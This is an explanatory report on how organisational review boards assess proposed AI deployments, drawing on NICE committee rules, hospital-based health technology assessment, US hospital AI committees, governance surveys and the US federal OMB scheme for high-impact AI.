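# How cross-functional review boards decide which AI deployments should proceed

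## What review boards decide and how health care came to use them

A review board is a standing group from several departments or professions that decides, or advises, whether a proposed use of a technology should go ahead. Hospitals have had such boards for decades, for drugs, scanners and surgical equipment. Hospitals, companies and public agencies now set up similar boards for artificial intelligence (AI). These boards review AI use cases. A use case is a particular AI system used for a specific purpose, in a specific setting and for a specific group of people. For each one, the board judges whether the organisation should go ahead on present evidence.

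A review board's decision applies only to one organisation and one purpose. A hospital may sensibly let a language model draft letters to patients but not suggest diagnoses. Another may refuse even the letters because it has nobody to check the drafts.

### Regulation, adoption and procurement

Regulators and purchasing departments also judge new technology, but their decisions differ from a review board's. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a product is safe and effective enough for a company to sell it for a stated use. A purchasing department decides which supplier to buy from, at what price and on what terms.

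Before a hospital adopts a program that predicts which patients are about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the regulator examines the maker's studies and the purchasing department compares offers. The review board handles the questions about adoption that neither of them asks: whether the nurses on these wards have time to answer the program's alarms, and whether its predictions hold for this hospital's patients. *From scanner to scalpel*, a paper on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, describes a gap between a product's authorisation and a clinic's readiness to use it. According to the paper, individual organisations in many health systems make the key decisions about validation, safety and oversight on their own.

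Many AI use cases never go before a regulator. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 53% of US hospitals used AI for scheduling in 2025 and the same share used it for billing. US medical device law generally does not cover such administrative software, so the hospital's own review may be the only one. Purchasing departments can miss a use case too, because a supplier may add AI features to software the hospital already owns. Such upgrades can be hard to spot, according to *AI Governance in Health Systems* (Parker, Economou and Silcox), which drew on a working group of six US health systems and interviews with others.

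### Health technology assessment and NICE

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the structured comparison of a drug, device, test or service with current practice, to help decide whether to adopt or pay for it. Many countries have a national body for this work. One of the best known is England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which the government founded in 1999. England divides decisions about a new medicine among three bodies. The medicines regulator licenses the drug, NICE judges whether the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for it, and the NHS negotiates with the manufacturer.

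When a NICE committee recommends a medicine in a technology appraisal, the NHS bodies that pay for care in England have a legal duty to fund it, normally within three months. The doctor and patient still decide whether the medicine is suitable. NICE's clinical guidelines carry no such funding duty, though NHS staff should take them into account.

HTA has its own vocabulary, and four of its terms matter to any review board. The comparator is what would be done without the new technology. For an AI system that drafts discharge letters, the comparator is doctors writing the letters themselves, as they do now. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in full health, or its equivalent in longer life of lower quality, so two years at half of full health count as one QALY. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of a technology divided by its extra health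 benefit, compared with the comparator:

ICER = (cost of the new technology − cost of the comparator) ÷ (QALYs with the new technology − QALYs with the comparator)

A test that costs £2,000 more per patient than current practice and adds 0.1 QALY has an ICER of £20,000 per QALY, which NICE would compare with its cost-effectiveness threshold. Opportunity cost is the benefit lost when money or staff time goes to a proposal instead of its best alternative use. If a hospital assigns two nurses to answer an AI system's alarms, the opportunity cost is the best other care those nurses could have given.

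A bank that reviews a customer-service chatbot has no QALYs to count. It does have a comparator and an opportunity cost.

### Assessment inside hospitals

A national body can assess only some of the technologies that hospitals might adopt, and it cannot know the staffing or patients of each hospital. Many hospitals therefore carry out hospital-based HTA, in which a hospital or hospital group does its own assessments to inform its own decisions. *Effects and repercussions of local/hospital-based health technology assessment (HTA)* (Gagnon, Desmartis and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 18 studies of the practice, including a 1990 survey in which 43 of 50 Canadian teaching hospitals assessed technologies in some form, though only 23 had a formal structure for doing so.

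Two kinds of hospital committee do closely related work. Drug committees, which many hospitals call pharmacy and therapeutics committees, decide which medicines the hospital stocks and under what conditions doctors may prescribe them. Value analysis committees in US hospitals review products, services and equipment. Zhang (2026), in *Integrating Value Analysis into Healthcare Leadership*, defines value analysis as a structured review by several disciplines of clinical, operational and financial effects before the hospital commits resources. Zhang contrasts this with traditional procurement, which concentrates on efficient purchasing, and argues that value analysis may remain merely advisory unless leaders build it into the formal approval process. The argument is conceptual and rests on no new data.

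Older evidence suggests that health technology assessment (HTA) in hospitals can easily become little more than budget control. Gagnon and colleagues describe interviews from 1995 with 48 people at 30 US hospitals, insurers and other health organisations. Hospital decision makers used HTA almost exclusively to decide on purchases and contain spending. Outside the drug committees, they did little or no formal evaluation of changes in patient outcomes.

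In 2008 a group within HTAi, the international professional society for HTA, sorted hospital-based HTA into four forms: ambassadors, mini-HTA, internal committees and specialist units. Ambassadors are influential clinicians who spread assessment findings through their organisations. They can change practice but do not decide on proposals. A programme in Alberta, Canada, used ambassadors to inform clinicians about research on chronic non-cancer pain.

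A mini-HTA is a short questionnaire about the technology, the patients, the organisation and the finances. A single professional usually completes it with data from the hospital, and managers use the answers in their decision. Danish hospitals have used mini-HTAs when introducing new technologies.

The internal committee comes closest to a review board. It brings together people from several disciplines, often for one occasion only, to read the evidence and make a recommendation. Its answers can be more varied than yes or no. One programme in Alberta received requests to assess 68 technologies over five years:

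| Outcome | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Approved | 12 |
| Approved as urgent | 3 |
| Approved for restricted use with a clinical audit | 21 |
| Approved for research use only | 14 |
| Referred to another review body | 3 |
| Incomplete and dropped | 15 |

Restricted and research-only approvals together outnumbered full approvals by more than two to one.

Committees can also fail badly. A task force of physicians at a US teaching hospital assessed biliary lithotripsy, which breaks up gallstones with shock waves, and the hospital bought the equipment. A 1995 case study called the result an engineering disaster. The physicians had been too optimistic about limited data, and their mandate did not include comparing lithotripsy with alternative technologies.

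A specialist unit employs full-time assessors who write reports for decision makers. The unit at McGill University Health Centre in Montreal made 63 recommendations in 55 reports between 2004 and 2011, and the hospital incorporated 45 of the recommendations (71%) into its policy. When a recommendation failed, the most common reason was that nobody had identified which administrator should carry it out.

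Hospitals often act on the assessments they commission, and managers and clinicians tend to think well of them. However, Gagnon and colleagues found few quantitative evaluations and no clear comparisons with hospitals that didn't use assessments, so it is still unclear whether patients do better as a result.

Hospitals can combine the forms. *Advancing hospital-based health technology and impact assessments* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore General Hospital does so. Staff who want an expensive technology write a two-page proposal, a specialist team spends two weeks on mini-HTAs, and a committee then approves, rejects or defers the proposal. In 2023 and 2024 the hospital reviewed 15 proposals worth more than $40 million in total. Five were for AI and went through the same process as proposals for surgical robots and radiology equipment. Ten of the 11 senior leaders who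 answered a survey were satisfied with the new process, but their satisfaction is only weak evidence that the decisions were good.

### AI use case review in 2025 and 2026

Parker and colleagues found that some US health systems had added AI to their existing software review, while others had created a separate process or combined the two. The steps are similar in each case. Staff register a proposed tool, and reviewers examine matters such as its performance, privacy, safety and fit with clinical work. A group then discusses the findings and either sends a recommendation to the people who decide or, if it has the authority, makes the decision itself. It may recommend a pilot first and review the tool again afterwards.

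Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, reviewed frameworks for AI in health care and found that they generally recommend a governing body with clinical, technical, ethical and legal members as well as patients. One of these frameworks already covered 52 models at Duke University Health System when its developers published it. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, recommends a committee at every institution. Hussein and colleagues point out that many frameworks assume the staff and money of a large academic hospital, which smaller hospitals may lack.

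Hospital review boards have many AI proposals to consider. Richwine and colleagues analyzed 2,203 hospitals in the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey and found that 81% used AI of some kind. Generative AI, which produces text or other content, had reached 77% of hospitals, more than double the previous year's share. Hospitals that used AI reported about nine of the 16 uses listed in the survey.

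The 2024 round of the same survey gives the best count of hospital committees. It covered predictive AI, which estimates a patient's risk or forecasts an event. That year, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, and 66% of those had a committee or task force specifically for predictive AI that was accountable for evaluating it. Together, these figures mean that a little under half of all US hospitals had such a group. This may miss hospitals that assign the evaluation to a committee with broader responsibilities.

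Surveys get higher numbers when their questions are looser. The Healthcare Financial Management Association and the market research firm Eliciting Insights surveyed 233 health systems in the second quarter of 2025. About 70% of finance chiefs said they had some kind of AI governance process, but far fewer had a mature one. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* gives the figure as 18%, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* gives it as 17%. Both articles report the same survey, so they do not confirm each other.

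The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 130 executives in governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship. According to *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026), 52% said their company had a central AI council, steering committee or equivalent, 36% said it relied on decentralised or function-level coordination, and 12% said it had no formal coordination.

An older survey found fewer committees. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) presents a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 respondents by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. Although 77% of respondents said their organisation was working on AI governance, only 39% reported an AI governance committee. The IAPP published the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and the respondents may have been more interested in the subject than most. On the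 other hand, the sample included small companies, which may not need a committee.

Some much lower figures measure something else. ISS Governance's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) reports that 245 of 3,048 US companies (8%) disclose oversight of AI by their board of directors. Directors seldom rule on single use cases. Thomson Reuters reported that 72% of nearly 3,000 companies conduct no AI impact assessments, but the researchers worked from public information, so that share could include companies that keep their assessments private.

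In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for US federal agencies, told the largest agencies to convene AI governance boards of senior officials. It also set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment and an impact assessment.

About half of US hospitals and large companies probably have a body that could act as a review board. The surveys do not separate bodies that rule on individual use cases from those that write policy or share advice, so the proportion with a working review board is likely smaller.

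### The path of a proposal

Before a board can review anything, the organisation has to choose its members and settle whether they decide or advise. Staff then sort the proposals, since few boards can study them all, and turn each one into a question that evidence could answer. The board sets out what evidence the proposer must bring. It weighs benefits against drawbacks, usually with some uncertainty remaining, then meets, decides and gives its reasons. Approval may depend on the proposer collecting more evidence during use. Once the system is running, someone has to monitor it, and the organisation has to be ready to withdraw it if the evidence is unfavourable or the system proves unsafe or not worth keeping. Health care developed these steps mainly for drugs and devices. AI systems can change after approval, sometimes without the organisation noticing, which affects how much of the older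 practice a board can borrow.

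## Choosing the members and settling the board's authority

Before the first proposal arrives, an organisation has to decide who will sit on its review board and what will happen to the board's conclusions. The US teaching hospital that bought the failed gallstone machine chose its all-physician task force badly. Gagnon and colleagues, summarising Weingart's 1995 case study, report that the decision makers lacked the expertise to judge whether the machine was feasible or would pay for itself. The hospital had formed the task force just for this purchase, with little formal procedure, and had no official strategic plan to judge the purchase against.

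An engineer and an accountant might have spotted some of the trouble, but they might still have missed the rest because the same mandate would have kept them from considering alternatives. A board needs both members who can question a proposal and permission to ask what else the organisation could do.

### Members from several departments

Most writers on hospital committees favour a mixed membership. Rosenstein and colleagues surveyed 19 hospitals in the western United States in 2003. According to a review by Gagnon and colleagues, those that evaluated technology successfully had dedicated resources to the work and had committees from several disciplines, including physicians. Other writers in the same review recommend a single committee with doctors, nurses, administrators, finance staff and, eventually, patients. They argue from experience and case studies, and none of them compared hospitals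 with mixed committees against similar hospitals with narrow ones.

The case studies do suggest why a mix of members might help. Patail and Aranha (1995) described a US hospital whose assessment team included managers and biomedical engineers. Because of the team's work, decision makers no longer had to accept manufacturers' information without question. The hospital implemented 13 of the 16 technologies the team approved between 1988 and 1993.

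Taking part also seems to make staff more willing to use what the board approves. Most Danish decision makers in one survey said that mini-HTAs made new technologies easier to introduce. People who had helped with the assessment understood the technology better and felt some ownership of it. This is a good reason to give nurses a seat when the board reviews an AI system that raises alarms on their ward. The system is useless if they ignore it, and they know how many alarms they can answer.

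A broad committee has drawbacks too. Some members may not know how to appraise a scientific study. When Cram and colleagues surveyed US clinical engineering departments in 1997, 20 of the 25 that used an assessment process found it useful, but some complained of internal politics, the time it took and poor decisions by committees that did not understand the subject.

### NICE's standing orders

NICE's *Terms of Reference and Standing Orders* (September 2023) is a useful model because its detailed committee rules cover situations that new boards are often unprepared for, such as a tied vote or a meeting where half the members attend but essential ones are absent. Details may change, since NICE scheduled a review for September 2026.

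NICE has four technology appraisal committees, each with up to 25 voting members including the chair. A fifth committee, for highly specialised technologies, has up to 15. NICE recruits members from the NHS, universities, life sciences companies and the field of regulation. It also recruits lay people who understand how patients and the public see health care, and they have a vote too.

NICE normally advertises committee posts publicly and asks every candidate for a role the same core questions at interview, according to its *Appointments to advisory committees policy and procedure* (2026). Members usually serve three years, and NICE can renew the term up to a total of ten. Employees of the health department can't be members, nor can staff from the national commissioning functions of NHS England, which buys specialised care. This keeps officials with a direct stake in health spending from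 voting, though they may attend and advise.

A hospital or company can't follow that rule literally, since nearly everyone on its board will be an employee. It can still keep the executive sponsoring a project from voting on it.

A committee can do business only if at least half its members are present, which means 13 for a full committee of 25. Even with a quorum, the chair may suspend or adjourn the meeting if the members present don't represent a wide enough range of interests for the topic. An AI board would need this rule if, for example, only its lawyers and software engineers came to a meeting about a tool for nurses.

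NICE can invite outside experts, such as people with deep knowledge of a disease, to help the committee interpret the evidence on a topic. These experts have no vote and do not count towards the quorum.

Committees normally decide by consensus. The chair may call a vote, but must first consider whether another meeting would likely bring agreement. Members then vote anonymously, and a simple majority of those present decides. The chair votes with the rest and has a second, casting vote in a tie. Members can't vote by proxy. At the minimum attendance of 13, seven votes could settle a matter for a committee of 25.

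Anonymous voting probably matters more inside an organisation than at NICE. A junior analyst who sits on a board with the chief medical officer may hesitate to raise a hand against a favoured project. After the decision, NICE members must stand by the committee's recommendation and may not speak against it in public. This protects individual members from lobbying but hides how strong the disagreement was. NICE's *Developing the guidance* offsets this slightly by requiring the published minutes to note when a vote took place.

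The chair can act for the committee between meetings when a decision is urgent and a special meeting isn't feasible. A majority of the members present can suspend the standing orders, but the committee may not do formal business during the suspension, so members can't use it to push a decision through. NICE's audit committee reviews each suspension.

All this takes a lot of time. When recruiting committee members, NICE (2025) asked for 12 day-long meetings a year, plus an annual away day and substantial reading, and it expects members to attend at least 75% of meetings. Few organisations could spare 25 people for that. A board of eight or ten can use most of the same rules, but those on quorum and spread of interests matter more to a small board because a single absence can leave a whole profession unrepresented.

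### Conflicts of interest

NICE (2025) distinguishes three responses to a declared interest in its policy on declaring and managing interests. A member whose interest poses no serious problem declares it and participates fully. A partially excluded member can join the discussion or answer questions, but cannot help develop the recommendation or decide on it. A completely excluded member has no input on the topic, and NICE may also withhold the confidential papers from them.

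A financial conflict of interest usually excludes a member completely. A member who works for a competitor of the company under review leaves the room, but one who once advised that company on an unrelated product can declare the work and stay, unless most of their income comes from the company.

NICE also counts non-financial interests, such as having published a clear opinion on the product or being active in a trial of it. For these interests, the chair and staff weigh the risk of bias against the loss of the member's knowledge, and often require only declaration or partial exclusion. NICE does not count living with the disease under discussion as an interest, so patients need not declare it.

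These distinctions suit AI use cases. The data scientist who built a hospital's prediction model knows more about it than anybody else, but also has a reputation that depends on it. Partial exclusion fits this case, so the data scientist explains the model, answers the board's questions and leaves before the decision. A manager with shares in the supplier should take no part at all. The nurses who would use the tool also have a stake in it, but their stake is much like that of patients at NICE, and their experience is the reason to include them.

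NICE will not appoint anyone whose interests would probably exclude them from more than half of a committee's discussions. An organisation that builds most of its own AI systems may find that this rule keeps its best technical staff off the board, but it can still call them as witnesses. In fields with very few experts, NICE may likewise hear from a specialist with a conflict of interest, who takes no part in the decision.

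Excluding members can also leave a meeting without a quorum, and NICE then allows no business until enough members are present. NICE can bring in members from a sister committee, but a small organisation with one board would need to name deputies in advance.

Asking members with a conflict of interest to withdraw from the meeting doesn't work when every member shares the interest. NICE treats a benefit to a member's employer as an indirect interest, which the member usually only has to declare. The members of a company's internal board all have the same employer, so if the chief executive has publicly promised an AI product by the spring, none of them is neutral when the board reviews it.

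### Advice or approval

NICE's committees formally only advise. They send their recommendations to an internal group, the guidance executive, which acts for NICE's board. Under NICE's procedures, this group approves the guidance for publication if the committee kept to the government's referral and the agreed scope. The NHS is then legally required to fund what the committee recommended. An advisory committee can therefore come close to deciding a matter if the people above it review its procedure without reopening the evidence.

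Hospital committees also tend to advise rather than approve. In the survey by Rosenstein and colleagues, 42% of the 19 hospitals had a dedicated technology assessment committee, and 28% of those committees could approve a technology directly. The 28% is only a rough guide because it represents a handful of committees at most. Respondents said the other committees' recommendations fitted well with their hospital's mission and strategic plan.

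The studies that Gagnon and colleagues collected suggest that the influence of advice varies widely. In the 1995 interviews at US hospitals and insurers, managers rarely went against a committee's recommendation on a purchase. Saaid's 2011 study of four Australian hospitals found that formal assessment had very little influence. The private hospitals in that study decided informally, with business strategy in mind and under strong pressure from physicians.

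Zechmeister and Schumacher (2012) compared assessors' recommendations with decisions in Austria. Decision makers followed the recommendation completely in 48% of the reports on investment and reimbursement. In another 40%, they conditionally accepted technologies the assessors had not recommended. In the remaining 12%, they were stricter than the assessors.

A recommendation can also fail because no administrator is responsible for carrying it out. This was the most common obstacle for McGill's assessment unit in Montreal, which also faced lack of funds, complicated administrative changes, fear of legal action and technology that was already in place. McGregor, who studied the unit's record, advised hospitals to identify who asked for each assessment, who has authority to accept it and who will act on it. McGregor and Brophy added that reports should ideally arrive within six months.

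Having no administrator is particularly dangerous for AI use cases, because boards often approve a system on the understanding that a person will check its output. If the board lets a model draft patient letters provided that a doctor reads each one, a named manager has to make sure that doctors have time to read the letters and do read them.

A reasonable argument for leaving the final decision with an executive is that the executive holds the budget and will answer for the results, while a board member who approves a project may never have to deal with it again. But an executive under pressure to show progress can quietly ignore the board's advice. An organisation can address much of this concern by requiring the executive to reply to the board in writing, with reasons, before a system goes live. The case for letting the board block a project is stronger where a mistake could seriously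 injure somebody.

### Savings and outcomes

McGill's unit also has one of the better-known estimates of how much an assessment programme saves. According to Gagnon and colleagues, 19 of the reports the hospital accepted saved it resources. McGregor could estimate the savings for 15 of them, which totalled about CAN$9.8 million over eight years.

The estimate assumes that the hospital would otherwise have authorised every technology the unit recommended against, which nobody can verify. Some of those purchases might have fallen through anyway for lack of money or a determined sponsor. If projects worth half the total would have fallen through, the unit saved half the estimated amount. An AI board that reports savings from rejected proposals will face the same difficulty. It could make its figure more credible by recording beforehand which proposals already had a budget and an executive's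 support.

The wider evidence is limited. The 18 studies in the 2014 review are mostly surveys, interviews and case studies, and six of the publications date from before 2000. Insiders carried out more of the evaluations than outsiders did. Gagnon and colleagues graded the quality of the studies but didn't use the grades when they interpreted the results, because their aim was exploratory.

Even the results for patients are hard to attribute to a committee. In a 1989 case study of two US hospitals with assessment units, Veluchamy and Alder reported that patients got new treatments sooner and that hospital stays fell by 42% for laser angioplasty, a way of opening blocked arteries. The treatment itself may explain the shorter stays. The review supports the modest conclusion that hospital assessments often influence purchases and sometimes save money. It does not provide a good estimate of how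 much a board would improve an organisation's decisions.

### Two hospital AI committees

Two US academic health systems have published documents showing how they handled their AI committees' membership and authority. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* sets up a committee for AI in patient care and hospital operations. *S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2023) describes the Analytics Oversight Committee at UC Davis Health, which started in March 2021 and oversees advanced analytics models, including AI, for clinical decisions and research. In the table, informatics means the clinical specialty that deals with health data and information systems.

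| | Michigan Medicine | UC Davis Health |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine voting units: physician, nursing, pathology and radiology informatics, chief medical office, innovation, ethics, IT, and quality | Practising clinicians, biostatisticians, informatics specialists, epidemiologists, and staff from operations, IT, diversity and compliance |
| Guests without a vote | Patient experience, legal, compliance and accreditation staff, among others | None listed |
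| Rule for approval | Unanimous vote of the voting members present, with at least six of the nine units represented | None given |
| Decisions | Endorse or defer | Approve, approve subject to a pilot, decline to evaluate further, or decommission |
| Resources | A separate IT committee handles requests for funding | The committee oversees the use of specialist data science staff |

Neither list includes patients. Michigan Medicine invites its patient experience office when the committee needs it, and Williams and colleagues name no patient member, although the frameworks that Hussein and colleagues reviewed generally recommend one. NICE gives lay members a vote and can also give one of them a specific role. Two or three committee members introduce each topic to the others, and one of them can be a lay lead, who concentrates on evidence from patients and carers. An AI board could easily do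 something similar by asking one member to speak to the experience of the people affected by a deployment, whether they are patients, customers or job applicants.

Neither committee lists a finance member. At Michigan, this is because another committee handles the money. The arrangement spares clinicians from arguing about budgets, but it also means the people who judge a tool's merits don't have to weigh it against other uses of the same staff and funds.

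Michigan's unanimity rule lets any voting member in the room, such as the ethics representative or a radiologist, block an endorsement alone, which no single member can do under NICE's majority rule. Unanimity makes sense when a wrong approval is much worse than a delay, but members may come to use the veto to bargain or, perhaps more often, feel awkward about being the only one to object. Anonymous voting would help with the awkwardness.

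Only people who attend a meeting can use the veto. The committee can endorse a tool with six of its nine units present, even if ethics, nursing and quality are all absent. Michigan asks each unit to send a representative to every meeting, but its charter has no equivalent of the NICE chair's duty to consider which members are present.

The time commitment is also far smaller. Michigan's committee meets for 90 minutes a month, or 18 hours a year, and members do some further work between meetings. The co-chairs therefore do much of the work themselves. They meet the person making the request, look for existing tools that do the job, check the data and present their findings. This is efficient, but it gives two people considerable influence over what the others see.

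Michigan's committee can defer a proposal but can't reject it outright. Its influence comes largely through the IT department, which consults the committee before assigning staff and money to an AI project. A tool that needs no help from IT, such as a new feature in software that a clinic already uses, may meet less resistance, even though under the charter sponsors should seek endorsement before deploying any AI in clinical work or operations.

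UC Davis has delegated oversight to its committee. By the time of the 2023 paper, the committee had evaluated 20 models and approved 14, some on condition of a successful pilot. It sent 11 of the 14 to the health system's data scientists and biostatisticians for closer examination. It rejected one proposal because the departments involved did not agree on it, and it shut down one model over doubts about the fairness of the information the model used. Williams and colleagues, who work at UC Davis, give no data on how patients fared, so the counts show that the committee was active but not whether it chose well.

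### Bias towards technology already in use

Good membership rules do not guarantee neutral evidence, because whoever prepares the board's assessments may favour what the organisation already does if they work for it. Ouimet, Lalancette and Racine (2017) tested this in Quebec in *Health technology assessments conducted in health care facilities*. They coded the recommendations on 108 technologies, 48 of them assessed by McGill's unit, in 87 reports by four hospital assessment units.

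The researchers predicted that the units would favour technologies already in use, whatever they concluded about effectiveness. They expected this bias because hospital managers ask for assessments voluntarily, so a unit that keeps telling them to give up familiar equipment may stop getting requests. The units also have scientific reputations to protect.

| Technology at the time of assessment | Assessed | Recommended | Share |
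|---|---|---|---|
| Already in use in the hospital | 58 | 44 | 76% |
| Not in use | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Assessors did not judge technologies already in use effective significantly more or less often than those not in use. Ouimet and colleagues found that technologies in use were still 62% more likely to receive a favourable recommendation after adjusting for that judgement, the type of technology, the number of technologies in the report and the unit. The size of this effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 88%. Among technologies they considered effective, the assessors recommended 97% of the 35 in use and about 68% of the 28 not in use. They made no explicit judgement of effectiveness for six technologies, all in use, but recommended five of them.

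Some of this preference for familiar technologies may be sensible, because a hospital that already owns a machine has paid for it and trained its staff, so keeping it costs less than buying a new one. The researchers also recorded effectiveness only as yes or no, so the familiar technologies marked "yes" may have had stronger evidence than the unfamiliar ones. They studied just four units and warn against generalising to others. Still, they noticed that assessors had no standard way of judging evidence, so a preference could easily influence their judgements. For example, a lack of data on dosage counted against a technology in one report but not in another.

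Organisations often discover AI systems after staff have started using them. A board that reviews a chatbot on which 300 employees already depend is in the same position as the Quebec units, and should expect to be lenient. As a precaution, the board can have the assessor write and sign a judgement of the evidence before anyone drafts a recommendation. It can also ask whether it would approve the system today if nobody were using it. If it would not, but keeps the system anyway, it can record the cost of switching as its reason.

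### External assessment groups

NICE puts more distance between the people who assess the evidence and the people who decide. For a standard appraisal of a single medicine, the manufacturer has 56 days to submit its evidence. An independent academic team, called the external assessment group, then examines the submission. The group can ask for clarification, criticise the company's economic model and rerun it with different assumptions. It writes a report for the committee and is responsible for the report's content and quality. The company may check the report for factual errors.

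Representatives of the group attend the committee meeting to answer questions. The chair asks them to leave before the committee agrees its recommendations, and the company's representatives and the invited experts must also leave. NICE staff stay but take no part in the decision.

Academics who will not vote have less reason to shape their findings around a preferred outcome, and committee members can freely criticise an analysis they did not do. Companies pay NICE a fee for each appraisal, but NICE commissions the assessors, so a company can't hire a friendlier team. An older NICE guide, *Involvement and participation*, describes an even more indirect arrangement, in which the public research funder NIHR commissioned the academic groups.

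The assessors do depend on NICE for contracts. NICE (2024) advertised for groups to provide assessment and related services worth an estimated £3.3 million in total. The largest part, £2.1 million over 21 months, was for assessing clinical and economic evidence. A group that wants its contract renewed has some reason to please NICE, just as the Quebec units had reason to please their managers.

The assessors carry weight with the committees. ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) reports that the cost-effectiveness ratio on which a committee bases its decision is closer to the assessment group's estimate in a growing share of topics, up from 55%. The ABPI represents pharmaceutical companies, which would generally prefer their own estimates. The figure could equally mean that committees rely on expert criticism or that they defer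 to it too much.

Few organisations can pay a university team to examine each AI use case, but they can still have one person test the system and others decide whether to deploy it. A data scientist from another division could do the testing, or two hospitals could assess each other's proposals. Neither the supplier nor the executive who wants the project should choose the tester.

### Outside evaluators at AI developers

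Some AI developers also let outsiders assess their systems. The nonprofit METR has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the safety research organisation Apollo Research has tested OpenAI's.

The main difference from NICE is who sets the terms. A drug company has to accept the assessment group that NICE commissions, whereas an AI developer that invites evaluators voluntarily can choose whom to admit and what to show them. There is also no equivalent of NICE's committee to receive the evaluators' report, and each developer still makes its own decisions about its models.

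Access to confidential material can differ too. NICE removes commercially sensitive material from the documents it publishes but gives committee members and assessors all the confidential information. A hospital or bank considering a developer's model may have only what the developer and its evaluators publish, and they may leave out information that matters to it. A large customer could ask to see more under a confidentiality agreement like the one NICE's committee members sign when they join.

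## Sorting proposals and stating the question

A board that reviews every proposal in full soon runs out of time. Michigan Medicine's committee meets for 18 hours a year, enough for 36 proposals at half an hour each, while Duke's framework already covered 52 models. An organisation therefore needs a filter for choosing which proposals deserve a meeting. It also needs a precise question for each of those, because some proposals are too vague to approve or refuse.

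### Price filters

The simplest filter is price. Gagnon and colleagues describe interviews from 1995 in which US hospitals said they assessed every new technology above a set price before buying it. Some set the threshold at $100,000 and others at $250,000. The hospital that Patail and Aranha studied set it at $500,000, and its team approved only 16 technologies in six years.

Price is a good way to sort proposals for scanners because everyone knows it before the purchase, it leaves little to argue about, and an expensive machine ties up money for years.

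Price is a poor guide to an AI tool's consequences. Suppose the company that supplies a hospital's record system adds a free feature that ranks patients' messages by urgency. A board that reviews only tools above a certain price would never see it, even though a bad ranking could leave someone with chest pain waiting until Monday. The same board would give a full review to a $600,000 program that forecasts demand for bed linen. A lower threshold would still miss the free feature, and the board would have to review many cheap, harmless tools.

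A US government contract shows how arbitrary a price threshold can be. In January 2026 the Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 deal with the data analysis company Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot. A purchase of that size would meet two of the three hospital thresholds but not the $500,000 one. None of the thresholds reflects the main risk, that the model may wrongly flag a business owner's pandemic loan as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency left the pilot off its public list of AI uses and had never convened its AI governance board. Managers told the agency's inspector general that the pilot was not a high-impact use, but the inspector general disagreed.

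### NICE's topic prioritisation

NICE chooses topics by asking where guidance would do the most good, according to a draft manual that went to its board in March, ahead of a public consultation (NICE, 2026). A single prioritisation board has chosen topics since May 2024 and had made 236 decisions by the time of the draft. About 6% of the health technologies that outsiders suggest reach guidance development. New medicines mostly skip this selection step and go straight to appraisal.

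A suggestion first has to fall within NICE's remit and address a national priority. The board can still consider a topic outside the priorities if it could greatly improve patients' lives or make services more efficient. Staff then write a briefing on six criteria:

- the effect on budgets
- the effect on services and staff
- the effect on the people concerned
- the quality of the evidence
- health inequalities
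- environmental sustainability

The board judges each effect as positive, negative, neutral or unclear, discusses the trade-offs and votes on whether the topic is a priority. It uses no scores or fixed weights. NICE gives the example of a fixed weight for population size, which would apply the same formula to common infections that clear up by themselves and to motor neurone disease, which is rare and debilitating. The drawback is that outsiders can't predict the result, so NICE publishes a short reason for each decision.

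An organisation could usefully copy how NICE handles topics it rejects. NICE's board may suggest research, point to another body's guidance or plan to look again when more evidence exists. A rejected topic can return after six months if new information answers the original objection.

NICE's filter is less useful as a model for choosing AI use cases, because it takes at least 12 weeks and normally excludes tools that send appointment messages or help plan staff rotas. The absence of NICE guidance on such a tool is therefore not evidence for or against it.

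### The US federal scheme

Rules written for AI usually sort proposals by their effect on people. Parker and colleagues found that a US health system may just register AI used for billing and reserve detailed review for tools that directly affect patient care. Some health systems have a separate process for FDA-authorised tools.

US federal agencies follow a more elaborate version. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set it out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, a memorandum it issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers new and existing AI but excludes national security systems and most research.

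In a memorandum, OMB gave the largest agencies 90 days to convene an AI governance board, though they could use an existing body. An official at deputy secretary level chairs the board, and the agency's chief AI officer is vice-chair. Its members must represent IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. These boards coordinate an agency's use of AI, but OMB does not require them to approve each use. It tells agencies to let accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk.

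AI counts as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition includes effects on people's access to housing, credit, jobs and government services, and on critical infrastructure. OMB also lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, screening job applicants and detecting fraud in government services. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition must tell the chief AI officer in writing, who can reopen the question at any time.

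High-impact uses must follow seven minimum practices:

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for the results expected in real use and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and possible harms |
| Monitoring | Look for harm, poor performance and changes in the system or its use |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage its risks |
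| Human oversight | Keep people accountable and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review, where appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and take account of their comments |

Like HTA, the impact assessment must compare the AI with the agency's existing process. Someone in the agency who took no part in development must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk.

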